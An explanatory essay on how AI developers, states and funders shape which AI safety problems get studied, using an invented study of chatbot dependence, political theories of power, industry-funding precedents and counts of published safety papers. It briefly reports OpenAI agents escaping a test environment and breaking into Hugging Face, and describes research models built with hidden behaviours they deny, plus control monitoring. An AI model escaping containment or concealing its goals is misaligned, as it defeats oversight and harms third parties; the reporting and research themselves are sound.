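# How the Power of AI Developers, States and the Public Shapes AI Safety Research

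## Who holds the resources that AI safety research needs

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts these harms into malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks; malfunctions, from unreliable answers to loss of human control; and systemic risks, such as upheaval in labour markets and damage to human autonomy.

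Much of the technical work falls into a few overlapping fields. Alignment researchers try to get an AI system to pursue the goals its developer or user intends. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to work out how it arrives at an answer. Evaluation means measuring what a model can do and how it behaves, ideally before release, such as whether it can help a novice make a weapon or whether it flatters people who are plainly wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that comes up often, people rate a model's answers, and the developer then trains the model to give the sort of answer they rate highly.

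Frontier developers, states and the public have the most at stake in AI safety research. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. States regulate those companies, fund some research and run institutes that test models. Members of the public use these systems or live with their effects, and people of different countries, ages and jobs do not all want the same things from them.

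Philanthropic funders and external evaluators act as intermediaries between these parties. Philanthropic funders pay for much of the work done outside companies. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which gets most of its money from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. External evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI chose two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, and Redwood is funded by a $36.6 million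 grant from Coefficient.

### Seven resources and their holders

Safety research needs money, computing power, access to models, skilled people, permission to publish, legal authority and deployment data (records of how people use a released AI system and how it responds).

| Resource | Main holders in late 2026 | What other researchers can get |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Frontier developers, for work inside the company; a handful of foundations and some governments, for work outside it | Grants, if the proposal suits the funder |
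| Computing power | Five technology companies own most of it; frontier developers use large blocks | Rented capacity, or credits from a developer |
| Access to models | The developer of each model | The public product; full access only to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download |
| Deployment data | The developer | Conversations that users choose to hand over |
| Skilled people | Developers, with nonprofits, universities and state institutes competing for them | Whoever will work for the salary on offer |
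| Permission to publish | Employers, and companies that supply data or access under an agreement | Freedom to publish work based on their own data |
| Legal authority | States | Rights that a law gives to users or researchers |

The row on computing power does not distinguish between owning chips and using them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from companies like these. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates of their use in December 2025, equivalent to 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic, both with wide margins of error. But most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers, as Epoch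 AI has pointed out, so a university with a large enough grant could rent some.

Access to computing power and staff therefore depends partly on money. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving, which expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, encourages the groups it funds to ask for bigger computing budgets and for salaries that can compete for talent. State institutes seem to find it harder to compete for staff. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview covered by TNW that the American and British institutes have struggled to keep theirs. But a grant does not give researchers a developer's logs of what its users type, or the power to demand them.

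### One invented proposal, from idea to publication

Suppose a university psychologist wants to find out whether a popular chatbot makes some of its users emotionally dependent on it. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. Dependence can look ordinary. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, one participant complained to the chatbot that it had stopped sending messages, gifts, flowers and poems. Another was sad to have only an AI to confide in.

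The psychologist first needs a funder who regards emotional dependence as a safety problem worth paying for. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needs active approval from both the grantmaker who investigates it and one other person, so either can block it. Coefficient also expects to keep turning down good proposals in favour of its most important bets. Few people make these decisions. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by Coefficient staff, estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year.

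She could turn to a developer instead. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits and lists directions the company finds promising under three headings: making models safer to open, understanding alignment failures, and measuring and forecasting risk. The company deliberately left the list open, so a study of dependence might qualify. But the credits are for research on open-weight models, and she wants to study the people who use one particular commercial product. OpenAI's pledge of November 2026 is closer to what she needs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the money goes to a research network on AI and children whose teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative findings. OpenAI did not name a study population or a period of data collection, so it is unclear whom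 the teams could study or what data they would have.

Her university's ethics board can also stop the study, and it should be able to. Some of the participants will be lonely or unwell, and this veto exists to protect them.

Data is the resource she lacks most. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) shows what a developer can do with its own data. The study combined an analysis of ChatGPT's records with a randomised trial. OpenAI, which held the records, analysed them, and the MIT Media Lab ran the trial (OpenAI, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). OpenAI's software made roughly 36 million automated classifications of more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness or dependence, without any person reading them. The team also followed about 6,000 heavy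 users of the voice mode for three months and matched their survey answers to their accounts. The trial gave 981 people different versions of ChatGPT and different conversation tasks for 28 days.

Phang and colleagues found that very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence, and that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. The second finding matters for anyone outside OpenAI because the company found its heavy users by picking the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on a given day, which requires access to everyone's messages.

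Researchers outside AI companies have to ask users for their chat histories. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and offered a $20 bonus for chat histories, which 237 people supplied. Donors may differ from other users, so the study used a Heckman selection model, which estimates what makes people donate and adjusts the results accordingly. This adjustment helps only as far as the model's assumptions hold. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts but had only 145 left after removing short exchanges and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. If dependence occurs mainly in a small group of heavy users, samples like these will include few of them, and probably not typical ones.

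A researcher could recruit people who already think a chatbot has harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) did this, partly through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people with such experiences. She would learn in detail what the harm looks like, but almost nothing about how common it is.

European law also gives researchers a way to obtain data without the developer's permission. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users exercised that right and passed their ChatGPT histories to researchers. Each user, rather than the developer, decides whether to share the data. Where no such right helps, researchers can collect what is publicly visible. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) did this with Character.AI,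 which has no programming interface for research. The study used only chatbots that anyone could open without an account. Because a platform's terms can be vague or forbid research altogether, it also cited a US Justice Department memo on good-faith security research in its defence.

A researcher could also run her own experiment. In one from the dataset behind *When Chatbots Accommodate*, 110 people talked every week for four weeks with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and remembered earlier conversations. An experiment like this gives her complete records and some control over the conditions. But it depends on a model that the developer can change or withdraw, and her participants are not using the product she set out to study. If she wanted to know whether a differently trained chatbot would cause less dependence, she would need the model's files and the computing power to retrain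 it.

Who decides whether the researcher can publish depends on how she got her data. If she used donated conversations, she has to satisfy only her university and a journal's referees. If she used company data, the agreement she signed determines what she can publish, and if she took a job at the developer, her employer decides. Developers do not always use this power to bury bad news. OpenAI published the link between heavy use and dependence under its own name. Two of the MIT researchers then worked with Shi, Fang and colleagues on another study involving OpenAI, a trial of 981 people. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reported that a month of daily five-minute personal conversations cut participants' stated preference for human support by 10.3%, though people may behave differently from the preferences they report. The paper also called on regulators to require independent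 audits of the large platforms. In this case, a developer's cooperation led to results that critics of developers can use.

A state can order companies to provide information that the psychologist can only request. In September 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, used section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. According to Lennett's *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (2025), the agency did not have to bring a case against any of them to do this. A year later it opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others over the risks of their products, and was reportedly preparing to request documents and executives' testimony, according to Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies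 Over Product Risks* (2026). Neither inquiry gives the psychologist a dataset, and what the psychologist can learn from them depends on what the agency chooses to ask and later makes public.

Most of the things that could stop a researcher's study would leave no public record. If a grantmaker passes over her proposal, or a company never answers her request for data, no paper appears, and a later count of papers won't show that one is missing. She may also choose another topic without ever being refused, because she heard at a conference that nobody gets this kind of data.

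### How the field came to need so much

AI safety research was already concentrated in 2014, when two organisations did almost all the work on a combined $1.75 million, according to estimates in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford mostly studied long-run strategy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California pursued its own technical agenda, which put little emphasis on deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots. The field was narrow because these two small groups had particular ideas about what mattered. They needed money for salaries but almost nothing from the companies that built AI.

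By 2016 more than 50 organisations had safety programmes, but the company teams were tiny. At the end of that year, Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each. Several people in such posts came from nonprofits and universities, so company salaries have been drawing researchers away from those institutions for about as long as the company teams have existed.

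States became involved later, when governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the report series that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Britain's AI Security Institute now supplies part of its secretariat. The foundations have meanwhile become more closely tied to the companies. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board, and that Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, and nonprofits are preparing to use the proceeds to expand, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

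Over the same years, the research shifted from hypothetical machines to products that around a billion people use. Researchers now need resources that belong to the makers of those products, to governments, or to funders whose wealth may rise and fall with the makers' share prices. Does this distribution decide which problems get studied? And can the research strengthen the organisations that hold the resources? The psychologist's study could do so even if she is honest, because a good account of what makes people depend on a chatbot would be as useful to a company that wanted to increase dependence as to one that wanted to reduce it.

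## What it means for an interest to shape a research agenda

A research agenda is the set of problems a field works on and the share of people and money each one gets. An interest here means a stake in how things turn out. For example, a company may gain sales or face lawsuits, and a government may gain a military advantage. Agenda influence is an effect of someone's interests on a research agenda.

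Suppose the psychologist who wanted to study dependence on chatbots gives up on getting the data and studies how chatbots answer medical questions instead. One fewer person now studies dependence, though nobody has lied and her new results may be sound. If the company withheld its records because it feared what she would find, its interest has slightly influenced the agenda. But she could have switched for the same lack of data if the company had withheld the records because its users had never agreed to share their conversations.

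### Biased results, capture and sincere belief

Shaping a research agenda means influencing which questions researchers ask, which is different from biasing their answers. The evidence of bias is strongest in medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a systematic review by Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. Yet the manufacturers' studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

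The apparent bias in pooled results of industry-funded trials may come partly from the choice of what to study. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most of the industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Even if each of these trials was accurate, doctors would not learn from them whether a competitor's drug worked better.

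Capture is a stronger charge than agenda influence. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. More generally, capture means that a body meant to serve the public comes to serve those it should oversee. An interest can influence a research agenda without involving a public body or causing harm. For example, a drug company that hopes to sell a malaria vaccine may improve the agenda by drawing scientists into a neglected field.

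Sincere belief is the hardest of the three to separate from interest. A foundation whose staff think loss of control over AI is the greatest danger will fund work on it, and may change the field a great deal, even if no one there stands to gain. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* grants that all researchers have identities, experiences and professional interests, but likens commercial sponsorship to a "megaphone" for those that match the sponsor's. A rich foundation can likewise amplify those that match its beliefs, with the same effect on the field. Conflict-of-interest rules do nothing about sincere beliefs, but a second funder with different beliefs might counterbalance them.

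### Keeping a question off the table

Political scientists had a similar argument about city government. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, and asked whose proposals won when people disagreed. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz objected that he had counted only the issues that came up for decision. They argued that people also exercise power when they sustain rules and values that keep an issue from coming up.

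Bachrach and Baratz discuss a citizens' commission that never vetoed anything the mayor proposed. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the mayor might have proposed only what he knew it would accept, in which case the same record could be evidence of great power. They added that people can dominate without knowing it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them. A grantmaker who has never rejected a proposal on chatbot dependence could have this kind of power, if researchers don't apply because they expect a refusal. It is also possible that no proposals were rejected because nobody wanted to study the subject.

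Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Bachrach and Baratz still looked for a conflict, even a hidden one, between what the powerful wanted and what others wanted. Lukes thought that power works best when it can "prevent such conflict from arising in the first place" (quoted in *Lukes on power*, 2010). People may come to want what suits the powerful. The political theorist Jon Elster described a related process in which people trim their desires to what seems feasible, without anyone manipulating them. The psychologist might sincerely lose interest in questions that need data she doubts she could get.

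The obvious objection to Lukes's view is that if both complaints and silence are evidence of power, no observation counts against it. Lukes answered that claims about people's real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute, but he left open how to find that evidence.

Sociologists of science have a partial solution in the idea of undone science, developed by Scott Frickel, David Hess and others. This is research that institutions leave unfunded, unfinished or ignored even though social movements or other groups outside science think it worth doing. Because these groups have asked for the research, an investigator doesn't have to guess what people would have wanted to know. But research can also remain undone for good reasons, such as cost, ethics or the lack of a workable method.

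Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015), in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, studied the industry's role in tooth decay research using 319 documents from the papers of a chemist who advised its research foundation. As early as 1950 the foundation was looking for ways to control decay "other than restricting carbohydrate intake". In 1966 the US National Institute of Dental Research began planning a programme to eradicate decay within a decade. The next year its advisory council named three main areas for research: fluoride, making mouth bacteria less harmful, and changes to diet. In 1969 the foundation convened its own expert panel, which included eight of the nine members of the institute's steering committee, and then sent the institute a report.

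Kearns and colleagues compared that report line by line with the institute's 1971 call for research proposals. They found that 78% of the industry's submission had gone into the call, word for word or in paraphrase. The call's priorities did not include ways of limiting sugar consumption.

The industry probably influenced the institute, since diet was on the institute's list before the industry's panel met and limits on sugar were missing afterwards. But we can't infer from the 78% figure what the institute would have written without the report. The institute's scientists had investigated a vaccine and plaque-dissolving enzymes in the 1960s, both of which the sugar industry also liked. The documents come from a single archive, and Kearns and colleagues could not interview the main participants.

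### Selecting among honest researchers

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) argues that a company can bias a whole field without persuading anyone. It starts with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Many cardiologists thought these drugs would prevent heart attacks, but they disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

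Drug companies funded two researchers, Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed possible deadly side effects of their drugs and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published a great deal and chaired an industry conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs, though he had held the same views before the companies paid him. A large randomised trial eventually showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

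To check that selection alone could do this, Holman and Bruner adapted a computer model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Twenty simulated researchers choose between treatment A, which succeeds 50% of the time, and treatment B, which succeeds 45% of the time. In each round, each researcher runs trials of the treatment they think is better, then updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

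Holman and Bruner made three changes:

- Researchers differ in productivity, starting with between 50 and 100 trials per round.
- They also differ in method. Each researcher's success rates for A and B come from normal distributions around the true rates, with variance σ². Some honest researchers therefore use methods that make B look better than A.
- In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. The replacement copies the methods of an existing researcher, k, with probability E<sub>k</sub> / ΣE, where E<sub>k</sub> is the number of trials k runs per round and ΣE is the total for everyone who could be copied.

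A company that sells B then gives F extra trials per round to any researcher whose method inflates B's success rate by more than a threshold, T. The money lets these researchers produce more evidence and train more successors, without changing anyone's beliefs or methods. Even small amounts of funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger amounts reduced that likelihood further. When σ² was zero, everyone used equivalent methods, so the company had nobody to favour.

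When an added public funder rewarded the most productive researchers, it tended to reward those the company had already made productive, and the field became less accurate. The public funder helped when it ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity.

*Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, a discussion of idealised models, treats this model as a counterexample to the claim that industry corrupts science by corrupting researchers. A counterexample only needs to be possible, so the model doesn't show how common selection is. Real researchers may also change under a sponsor's influence. *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* points to reciprocity theory, according to which even small gifts can make people feel indebted and return the favour without noticing.

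A funder can select researchers by topic in the same way that Holman and Bruner's company selects them by method. In a hypothetical field, 50 researchers work on topic A and 50 on topic B. Funders create 20 new posts a year and give 16 to people who work on A and 4 to people who work on B. If nobody leaves, after five years topic A has 50 + (5 × 16) = 130 researchers and topic B has 50 + (5 × 4) = 70. Topic B's share of the field has fallen from 50% to 35%, although nobody has falsified a result or switched topics. Its researchers may not feel neglected, because their number has grown by 40%.

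The imbalance can also outlast the funding preference that caused it. Suppose that from the sixth year funders have no preference, and new researchers follow their supervisors into A or B. With 130 supervisors on A and 70 on B, the next 20 posts would split 13 to 7, and the field would stay at 65% to 35% indefinitely.

### Food, tobacco and technology research

Research on other industries suggests that sponsors favour some topics. Alice Fabbri led a review of research on corporate influence over research agendas. It was a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a subject, and it found 36 articles. In 19 of them, according to the University of Sydney (2018), companies tended to prioritise research on products, processes or activities that they could sell. Seven others drew on internal industry documents, and ten asked researchers about their experiences.

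The 19 studies compared the topics of sponsored and unsponsored research at one point in time, so they don't show whether a company changed what researchers did or found people who were already doing what it liked. That distinction matters a great deal for an individual's integrity but less for the agenda, because selection also shifts a field.

The evidence that industry funding shapes research topics is mixed. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (Fabbri, Chartres and Bero, 2017) examined 121 studies that followed people over time to see how diet affects obesity. It found no significant difference in topics between industry-funded studies and the rest. But only 8.3%, about ten studies, disclosed food-industry funding, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Another study by Fabbri, described in *The intersections of industry with the health research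 enterprise*, found that about 40% of projects sponsored by the food industry concerned lack of physical activity, while 10% concerned highly processed foods. That gap may reflect the sponsors' influence, but measuring how much would require the same figures for projects with other funders.

Companies can also pay for accurate research that draws attention to other causes of a problem. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial distraction". Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer, and Coca-Cola funded work on inactivity and obesity. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so checking the results for errors would not have revealed the strategy.

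Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology companies do something similar when they support research on how users behave rather than on how platforms work. Social media companies have given outside researchers some data on what people post and share, but little on what people see or how the algorithms choose it. The researchers then study user behavior, partly because that is what they have data on. A company could shape a research agenda this way without funding anyone. The argument rests on examples, though, and doesn't establish how much research would have gone to platform design if the data had been open.

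### What seventeen interviews can prove

The most direct testimony on AI comes from 17 interviews with AI policy experts that Wei and colleagues conducted in January and February 2024. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and academic capture in 10. By agenda-setting they meant influence on policy debates, such as a company steering lawmakers towards some harms and away from others, so those 15 interviews are evidence about AI law rather than research. Academic capture is more relevant to research agendas because it includes company funding of university laboratories and academics' dependence on companies' computing power.

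According to a former congressional staffer, companies don't need to pay anyone to change sides, because they can back people whose sincere convictions already suit them. This matches Holman and Bruner's model. A think-tank leader thought that dependence on companies' computing power pushed academics towards research useful to those companies.

Interviews like these are good evidence that informed people have seen a practice or consider it plausible, and they can show how it works when no public record exists. They cannot measure how widespread it is, so 10 interviews out of 17 is not an estimate of the share of AI research that companies have captured. The experts were not a random sample, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer also showed them a table of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted answers they would not otherwise have given.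 Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured US AI policy.

Another weakness of asking researchers is that they may not notice outside influences on their own choice of topic. Morganroth, for example, could truthfully have told an interviewer that drug companies had not changed his views. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that studies disagree about whether ties to companies have skewed academic agendas, and that many of those studies rely on surveys and interviews.

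### A test for agenda influence

In the cases that follow, an interest shapes a research agenda if the agenda would differ without it. If shared belief and tractability (how feasible it is to make progress on a problem) explain the agenda as well as the interest does, influence is unproven.

The political theorist Brian Barry drew a similar line between power and luck. He defined power as the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction one wants, and luck as the probability of getting what one wants without trying. A developer that benefits from an agenda that researchers would have chosen anyway is lucky in this sense. Lukes and Haglund (2005) object in *Power and Luck* that this excuses the powerful too easily. They argue that if outcomes regularly suit the same group, we should ask what keeps that group in its position. They add that businesses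 can constrain politicians just by operating as they normally do.

Given their objection, one has to imagine away the stake itself, along with whatever people do because they anticipate how the company or government will react. Removing only the deliberate acts, such as a refused grant or a phone call to an official, isn't enough.

In the invented field, topic A has 30 more researchers than the 100 it would have had under an even split of new posts. The funders' interest may explain only some of those 30. Suppose A is easier to make progress on, and funders with no stake would for that reason have given it 14 of the 20 new posts each year. A would then have had 120 researchers and the other topic 80, so tractability accounts for 20 of the extra researchers and the funders' interest for the other 10.

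Nobody can observe the field without the interest, so the evidence has to be indirect.

| Evidence | Suggests that an interest shaped the agenda | Suggests belief or tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Topics change when a funder's stake changes | Topics change after a new result or method |
| Funders with different stakes | They favour different topics | They favour much the same topics |
| Unwelcome findings | Funding or access ends, as Winkle's contracts did | Support continues if the work is good |
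| Neglected questions | They stay neglected even when cheap and feasible | Researchers take them up once they become feasible |

None of these is decisive alone. For instance, funders with different stakes may also have different beliefs, and a funder can drop a project because it was poor. The comparison also has to cover the whole field, because Morganroth's beliefs explain why he tested heart drugs as he did but not why his method became the standard one. Counting the papers on each topic cannot explain this sort of outcome either, though it can show where to look.

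A developer that wants to sell a reliable product might pay for research on stopping its models from giving false answers. But academics might choose the same problem because false answers are easy to measure, so this research alone wouldn't show that the developer's interest had shaped the agenda. It would be more informative to compare it with research on a question that is just as easy to measure but whose answer could reduce the developer's sales.

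## What published safety research covers and leaves out

Published papers are the most accessible record of what safety researchers work on. Since 2024, several teams have sorted these papers by topic, and others have traced who paid for AI research. The teams agree that a few topics account for most of the work, but they disagree about what is missing because each defined safety research differently.

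### The most common topics

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper counted if a company's website linked to it or if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They searched the websites and looked for safety terms in titles on a public archive, then put each paper in the one category that fitted it best. They included only research on developing safe models, so their figures can't show whether companies neglect research on products already in use.

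The largest category, with 31 papers, was better use of human feedback. It included RLHF and attempts to extend it to tasks that people can't easily judge, for example by having two AI systems debate in front of a human. Interpretability came next with 19 papers, then robustness (behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs) with 10 and safety evaluations with 9. Together, these four categories accounted for 69 of the 80 papers.

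A classification from 2026 allows a rough comparison with the wider field. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 onwards, except those from NeurIPS 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as being about safety, based on their titles and abstracts. The number rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, or 8.3% of the papers covered that year. The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields, which the table below combines to match the company categories as closely as possible.

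| Topic | Company papers, January 2022 to July 2024 | Conference papers, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, alignment training and oversight | 31 (39%) | 621 (27%) |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 657 (28%) |
| Robustness and simulated attacks | 10 (13%) | 584 (25%) |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | 55 (2%) |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw for study) | 1 (1%) | 5 (0.2%) |
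| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 45 (2%) |
| Control (preventing harm by a model that works against its developer) | 0 | 9 (0.4%) |
| Everything else | 10 (13%) | 352 (15%) |

The categories in the two columns match only loosely. For instance, evaluations in the conference column include only tests for dangerous capabilities, while Delaney and colleagues also counted tests of whether a model is inclined to cause harm. But both columns show the same concentration. The conference subfields with the fewest papers were biological risk, with three, and the welfare of AI systems, with two.

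Each of the 80 company papers accounts for 1.25 percentage points, so a few omissions can noticeably change a topic's share. In *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, an online discussion of the 2024 study, a commenter wrote that its data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. Delaney and colleagues replied that most of the missing papers had no search term in the title and no link on the company's website. They declined to add the papers one by one because that would have treated the companies inconsistently. Adding seven interpretability papers, for example, would have raised that topic's share from 24% to 30%, but human feedback would still have had the largest share.

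The zero for multi-agent safety is also too low, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledged. Google DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI systems cooperate. The search could miss work like this if, for example, the title didn't contain the right words.

### A forecast about neglected topics

Delaney and colleagues also predicted what companies would do next, based on how each topic might affect their reputation, their regulation and the usefulness of their products. They expected three topics to stay neglected: multi-agent safety, safety by design (the search for ways to build AI that are safer from the start than today's methods) and model organisms. Model organisms are AI models deliberately built with flaws so that researchers can study them, as biologists study mice when experiments on people would be too risky.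 Delaney and colleagues thought companies would gain little money from building such models and might alarm the public or encourage regulation. They made an exception for Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered the method.

Anthropic has continued to support it. In *AuditBench*, a project from the company's fellowship programme for outside researchers, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours. Each model has one of 14 flaws, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and does not admit to it when asked. The team then built an AI agent to find the flaws. It succeeded more often when a model had learned its flaw from synthetic documents than from demonstrations. The team released all the models, so researchers elsewhere can test their own methods on them. Anthropic's support for this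 work does not contradict the forecast, which made an exception for the company.

Evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind is more relevant. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares company practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index reports that staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all mentor outside researchers on model organisms through MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had thought the subject too damaging to their reputations, they would probably not have let their names be linked to it.

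The forecast therefore looks too pessimistic about whether companies would support this research, though it is harder to establish how much of it they do. The Index counts 46 safety papers from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI between 2023 and May 2026, but does not sort them by topic. The five conference papers on model organisms suggest that the subject is still rare, but some of the work is never presented at a conference. Anthropic, for instance, published a replication of one of its model organisms on its alignment blog.

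A prediction about control has been more accurate. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it was promising. There were no company papers on control in 2024. By 2026 all three companies were offering mentoring on it, according to the Future of Life Institute, and OpenAI's daily operations included a monitoring system that read its internal coding agents' reasoning and actions and alerted the company to suspicious ones. Yet the conference classification included only nine papers on control from any source, so a count of papers can be a poor measure of what a company does.

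### Research on products in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about research on AI systems after release, the gap that Delaney and colleagues could not see. It draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). A keyword search and then an OpenAI model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from universities and 383 from companies.

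Strauss and colleagues found that about a sixth of the papers from the AI companies they studied concerned safety and reliability, compared with about an eighth of those from the universities. They divided the credit for joint papers, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for the company. Most of the companies' safety research dealt with training and testing models before release.

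The team then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight high-risk subjects, such as medicine and misinformation. The search matched 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of the universities' (217 of 3,578). Many of the matching papers were not among the 1,178 on safety. The next table lists the team's counts and the share of each group's total output they represent.

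| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
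| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their size, companies published much less than universities on medicine and misinformation, but twice as much on factual and coding errors. The two groups hardly differ on persuasion, flattery and addiction, the subjects closest to the psychologist's study of dependence on chatbots. Neither group published a paper on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Universities have no chatbot sales to protect, so something else must explain why they published none. They may have lacked data, which would make the companies partly responsible, or they may have been slow to notice the problem.

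Keyword searches like this one are crude. A paper counted towards finance if it contained the word "financial", and only 18% of the finance matches and 26% of the medical ones also passed the test for safety research. Many of the rest are probably about what AI can do for a bank or a hospital rather than what could go wrong there. But the search for behavioural risks used words such as "sycophancy" and "persuasion", so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only emotional dependence. The count also stops in March 2025, before several of the chatbot companion studies described earlier came out.

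The figures on testing are less clear-cut, because many papers could not be classified. When Strauss and colleagues asked two language models to sort the papers on testing and evaluation, only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with systems in use. The split was roughly the same for companies and universities. By contrast, research on bias, which includes models treating people differently by race, gender or income without good reason, had become mainly academic.

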